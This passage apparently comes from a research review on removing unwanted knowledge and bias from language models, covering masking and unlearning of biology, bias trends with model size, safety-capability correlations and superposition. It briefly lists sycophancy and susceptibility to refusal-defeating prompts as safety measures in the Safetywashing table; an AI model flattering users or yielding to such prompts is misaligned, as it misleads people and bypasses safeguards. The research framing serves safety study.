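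The researchers first checked that masking had separated biology from the other subjects inside the model. For 1,024 passages on each subject, they averaged the final-layer token vectors in each passage, then measured how far apart biology and the other subjects were. By all three measures they used, more masking increased the separation. The change was largest between the models with 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into two groups. General subjects and subjects close to biology also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

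Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent lowers the loss on general text while raising it on biology, with extra weight on words that the model predicts confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on general text while pushing all the weights away from their original values. It does not use biology text at all.
- RMU scrambles the activations on biology text, as described earlier.

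They tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the damage at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average. The comparisons below are between the ordinary model and the models with at least 60% masking.

| Unlearning method | Damage to general knowledge | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
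|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times greater in the ordinary model | About 4 times greater in the ordinary model |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times greater, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly greater, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times greater | No clear difference |

The neighbouring subjects were the harder test because none of the methods trained on them, so nothing protected them. Separation still helped a great deal with weighted gradient ascent. With RMU, the damage in every model was too small for the researchers to rank the models. General knowledge results under RMU did not perfectly follow the degree of separation either, since the model with only 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

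The weaker effect for weight divergence regularisation makes sense, because that method moves all the weights without using biology text, so it can hardly take advantage of a separation between biology and other subjects.

Masking probably changed not only entanglement but also where the models stored biology, because it concentrates the subject in the reserved weights. Knowledge in one place may be easier to remove even if its representation still overlaps with others. The models probably also knew different amounts of biology to begin with. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, full masking left the model with an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion. If the same happened here, a 0.4 rise in loss could mean different amounts of forgotten knowledge in different models.

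### How much of the entanglement comes from training

Ordinary training seems to produce a substantial part of the entanglement between biology and other subjects. The six models were given the same articles, so the subject matter alone cannot explain a fourfold difference in damage. Differences in starting knowledge may explain some of it, but GRAM's results show that a network can store subjects in separable places if it is trained to.

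Ordinary training does not encourage this, because sharing is useful. Roland and colleagues varied how often the main network learned from text about the four special story topics:

| How often the main network learned from this text | General text | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

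More sharing improved performance on every topic, including those the researchers wanted to remove. Separation therefore lowers performance even if nobody deletes a module.

Some entanglement would remain under any training method because the subjects themselves overlap. The weak filter removed no articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, yet performance on those subjects fell as if the model had lost 7% of its training. Learning biology evidently helps a model learn them. Cloud and colleagues similarly argue that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on it.

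The size of this unavoidable part is still unclear for real dual-use subjects. GRAM's general score covers web text, code and scientific papers, so it would barely drop if the model got worse at immunology or vaccine research, where removing virology is most likely to do damage.

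## Whether larger models separate or entangle more

GRAM removed more of a subject from larger networks, compared with ordinary models of the same size. It is hard to tell whether scale helps with removal in general, because studies of model size often mix three things: how much of an unwanted behaviour a model shows, how far the target overlaps with useful features inside the model, and how much capability the model loses when the target is removed. These can change in different directions as models grow. For example, a larger model has usually learned more about dangerous biology, but it also has more dimensions in which to represent that knowledge separately from other subjects, so removing it might do less damage.

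### Whether biased behaviour grows with size

Language models learn to predict what people write, including prejudiced text, and larger models predict better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, describes an early result from BIG-bench, a large set of language-model tests. Social bias grew with model size when the questions were ambiguous, meaning that the text did not contain the answer. For example, a man and a woman apply for a job, and the model must say which of them is bad with computers.

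Small models can seem fair on ambiguous questions because they understand little. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) tests models in Spanish and Catalan. A version of EuroLLM with 1.7 billion weights did best on the ambiguous Spanish questions, while the version with 9 billion was less accurate and more biased. But the small models that did well on ambiguous questions did worst when the text stated the answer.

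One form of bias can also grow while another shrinks. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on tweets in African American English and Standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. The researchers prompted the models to describe a person who writes like this, then compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" between the two dialects. These prompts measured covert prejudice because they didn't mention race. Other prompts named African Americans and measured overt prejudice.

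Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback also mainly changed overt prejudice. The researchers rated the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, while the covert average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

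Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, found a similar split in Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, before any safety training. To test implicit bias, they had each model fill two blanks, one linked to a good word and one to a bad word, from a shuffled list of five White and five Black names. An answer counted as stereotyped if it paired a White name with the good word and a Black name with the bad word. To test explicit bias, they asked the model whether it agreed with the stereotype. They ran similar tests for gender, age and disability. In the largest model, 72% of the implicit answers were stereotyped, compared with 3% of the explicit ones. This gap widened with model size.

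Some of this trend may come from larger models following the test's format better. A model that picks two of the ten names at random gives a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). A model that picks one name from each group but assigns them to the blanks at random does so 50% of the time. Random answers to the explicit question would count as agreement 40% of the time, because two of the five options express agreement. The 72% is too high for either kind of guessing, so the largest model is biased, but the rise from small models to large ones exaggerates how much the bias grew. Some of the larger models were also trained on several times as much text as some of the smaller ones.

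### Recent results depend on how the question is asked

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for many of the contradictions between bias studies. They present the same content to models in two ways. In the isolated version, they ask a model whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and separately whether it should hire James. In the comparative version, the model must choose between them. The parity gap is the rate at which the model favours one group minus the rate at which it favours the other, so 0 means equal treatment.

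They then correlated the size of the gap with the number of weights in 12 models, using five benchmarks for each of gender, race and religion. All 15 correlations were positive in the comparative version, and nine were statistically significant. In the isolated version, only one was significant. When the text contained enough information to determine the answer, the two versions gave similar results.

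A larger gap does not always mean more prejudice. On two of the benchmarks, the model had to choose which of two statements was more unusual, and it usually chose the one that contradicted a stereotype. A model could do this because it knows which stereotypes are common. On another benchmark, the model had to decide who should receive some advantage, and knowing common stereotypes would not justify favouring one group. The gender gap on that benchmark had a correlation of 0.82 with model size, but the models favoured women.

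Other recent studies disagree about the direction of the trend:

- *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger biases about politicians, countries and companies in larger models.
- *Edu-MMBias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA family, but in Qwen3-VL it rose up to 8 billion weights and was lower again at 32 billion.
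- *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to answer surveys as people would. The models' answers were too socially desirable, and increasingly so with size, yet the more capable models had slightly less of this bias. Size and capability are therefore not interchangeable.
- *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) measured cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than prejudices about groups. Larger models resisted them better, with smaller gains beyond 32 billion weights.

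Newer models still show covert dialect prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models to judge tenants, neighbours and roommates from sentences in different kinds of English. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average than Standard American English did. The size of this effect alone is weak evidence, because changing trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue, shifted the probabilities almost as much. The consistency across models is more convincing, since all ten shifted against speakers of African American English in the roommate setting.

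In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) fine-tuned models to treat equivalent tweets in the two dialects alike. This reduced the average disparity for some traits when the models were given one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not consistently hold when they were given both together.

Bias does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Larger models tend to avoid openly stated prejudice, but they often show as much bias as smaller models, or more, when given forced choices or indirect cues. Most of this evidence comes from models with public weights. Marcuzzi and colleagues left out proprietary models because of the cost, so the trend they found may not extend to the strongest systems.

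### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly which safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. Their method has three steps.

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescale each test to have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capability score. For 26 chat models, it accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results.
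3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety measure, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed.

The researchers scored every measure so that higher means safer.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
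| Bias questions whose text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Equal treatment in hypothetical decisions | 0.33 |
| Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusal (three kinds) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ambiguous bias questions | −0.37 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.40 as low. Tests of moral knowledge therefore behave like capability tests, while tests of bias mostly do not. The two kinds of bias question both come from the BBQ benchmark, but one tests reading comprehension and the other tests what a model assumes when the text gives no answer.

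These correlations are across different models, so they cannot show whether two abilities share structure within one model. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, not because one depends on the other. Similarly, more training data and compute improve both abilities in a model. Dangerous biology correlates with capability more closely than anything else in the table, yet O'Brien and colleagues filtered much of it out with hardly any loss on MMLU.

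A low correlation does not prove separability either. If every developer trained its models to the same bias score, that score could not correlate with capability, no matter how much bias and capability overlapped inside each model.

### Overlap between kinds of value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked inside individual language models to test whether they confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at four prices. People judged these qualities separately, with their ratings of morality and grammar correlating at only 0.05.

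The researchers measured entanglement in three ways.

1. They asked each model to rate the sentences for morality, grammar or price, and correlated the ratings.
2. They found a moral direction in the activations by subtracting the average for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way, measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction, and correlated the results.
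3. They reversed the moral component of the activations while the model rated grammar or price. If s is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, this changes each activation h to h − 2(h · s)s. Ordinary directional ablation had given them unreliable results.

Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, showed all three signs. Its ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46, and it gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children a grammar score of −3.77. The correlation in its activations reached 0.75 at one layer. Reversing the moral component raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral direction had been interfering with its price judgments. But the edit also lowered the correlation between its moral judgments and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers.

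Across models, the number of weights hardly predicted entanglement. It correlated with the moral–grammatical overlap at 0.03 and with the moral–economic overlap at −0.08. Activation width made little difference either. Cho and colleagues infer that superposition is not the cause, since a shortage of room should matter less in larger models. They suspect the overlap comes from the many uses of the word "good" in the training text, which would make it structural interference. Models without safety training had the same overlap in their activations, so safety training was not necessary to produce it.

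The inference is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The correlations with size were calculated from the models' ratings, not from the angles between directions inside them. They also pool models from different developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. Comparing models within a family reduces that problem. The table shows how strongly each model's ratings of grammar and price followed human ratings of morality.

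| Family and sizes | Grammar ratings, smaller → larger | Price ratings, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, 9B → 27B | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 3, 32B → 235B | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.34 → 0.53 |

As models got larger, entanglement fell in one family, rose in another, and both rose and fell in the third. This supports the claim that size has no consistent effect, though a modest effect could easily go unnoticed with so few models. The larger Qwen 3 model also uses only 22 billion of its weights at a time, so its total size overstates how much larger it is.

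### What superposition predicts for larger models

If a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap, wider models should have less of it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects this prediction to scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's prediction error as the model grows. The researchers trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues and controlled how many features each one stored.

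When a network stored only the most common features, its error came from the features it left out, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those were. In networks that stored all the features with overlapping directions, the error came from interference between features. Interference depends on the squared cosine between two directions, which averages about 1/m for many well-spread directions in m dimensions, as in the Welch bound. Doubling the width therefore halved the error for a wide range of feature frequencies.

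Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. Each model has one output vector per token, which it uses to score that token as the next one. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The models' prediction error followed

L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the error that does not depend on size. The best fit for α was 0.91, close to the 1 that the toy networks predict.

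Width grows much more slowly than the number of weights. In the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind built to study scaling, the number of weights grew as about m^2.52, where m is the width. A model with ten times as many weights is about 2.5 times as wide, and its average squared cosine is about 2.5 times smaller. Deleting a direction should typically do less accidental damage to any one feature by the same factor, since that damage also depends on the squared cosine.

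The total damage may not shrink, because a larger model may also store more features. If a model of width m has N features, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least N/m − 1 on average. Liu and colleagues' toy networks could keep about m²/2 features nearly at right angles. If a real model stored that many, the sum would be about 499 for a width of 1,000 and 999 for a width of 2,000. An edit to the wider model would do less damage to each feature but would slightly damage many more of them.

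These results are compatible with those of Cho and colleagues. Extra width reduces accidental overlap between unrelated tokens, but it does not by itself lead a network to separate moral from economic value if the training text links them. Liu and colleagues also measured only output vectors, and the average overlap across all pairs of tokens is weak evidence of how much one harmful feature overlaps with its nearest useful neighbour.

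We shouldn't expect much help from width for two further reasons. Liu and colleagues observe that developers seem to have grown models beyond about 70 billion weights mostly by adding layers instead of width. They also found that toy networks with more superposition made smaller errors than others of the same width, and they suggest encouraging superposition to improve small models. Developers who followed that advice would gain capability by packing features more closely together.

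### Whether removal becomes cheaper

The most direct evidence comes from applying the same method to models of different sizes, but there is little of it. Orgad and colleagues' pruning method removed more harmful behaviour from Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights than from a Llama model with 8 billion. But this comparison mixes two model families, and the results were slightly worse for the 32-billion model than for the 14-billion one. GRAM's scaling experiment is better controlled, although the ordinary comparison models also improved with size.

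Steering also did less damage to the larger model in two of the earlier experiments. Removing race and gender directions lowered the MMLU score of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 less than that of the 12-billion-weight version, and steering Llama towards a style harmed the 70-billion-weight model less than the 8-billion-weight one. Each experiment compared only two sizes, so some other difference between the models could be responsible.

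Erasing part of speech with LEACE had the opposite result, raising LLaMA's prediction error more with 30 billion weights than with 7 billion. Unlike race in an exam question, part of speech matters for almost every prediction, and a larger model may rely on it more. Larger models may therefore lose less capability than smaller ones when the erased information is unnecessary, but more when they need it.

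The removal experiments also cover a narrower range of sizes than the studies of behaviour. Orgad and colleagues pruned models with up to 32 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with up to 5 billion. Zhao and colleagues measured bias in models with up to 405 billion weights, about 80 times as many as the largest GRAM model has.
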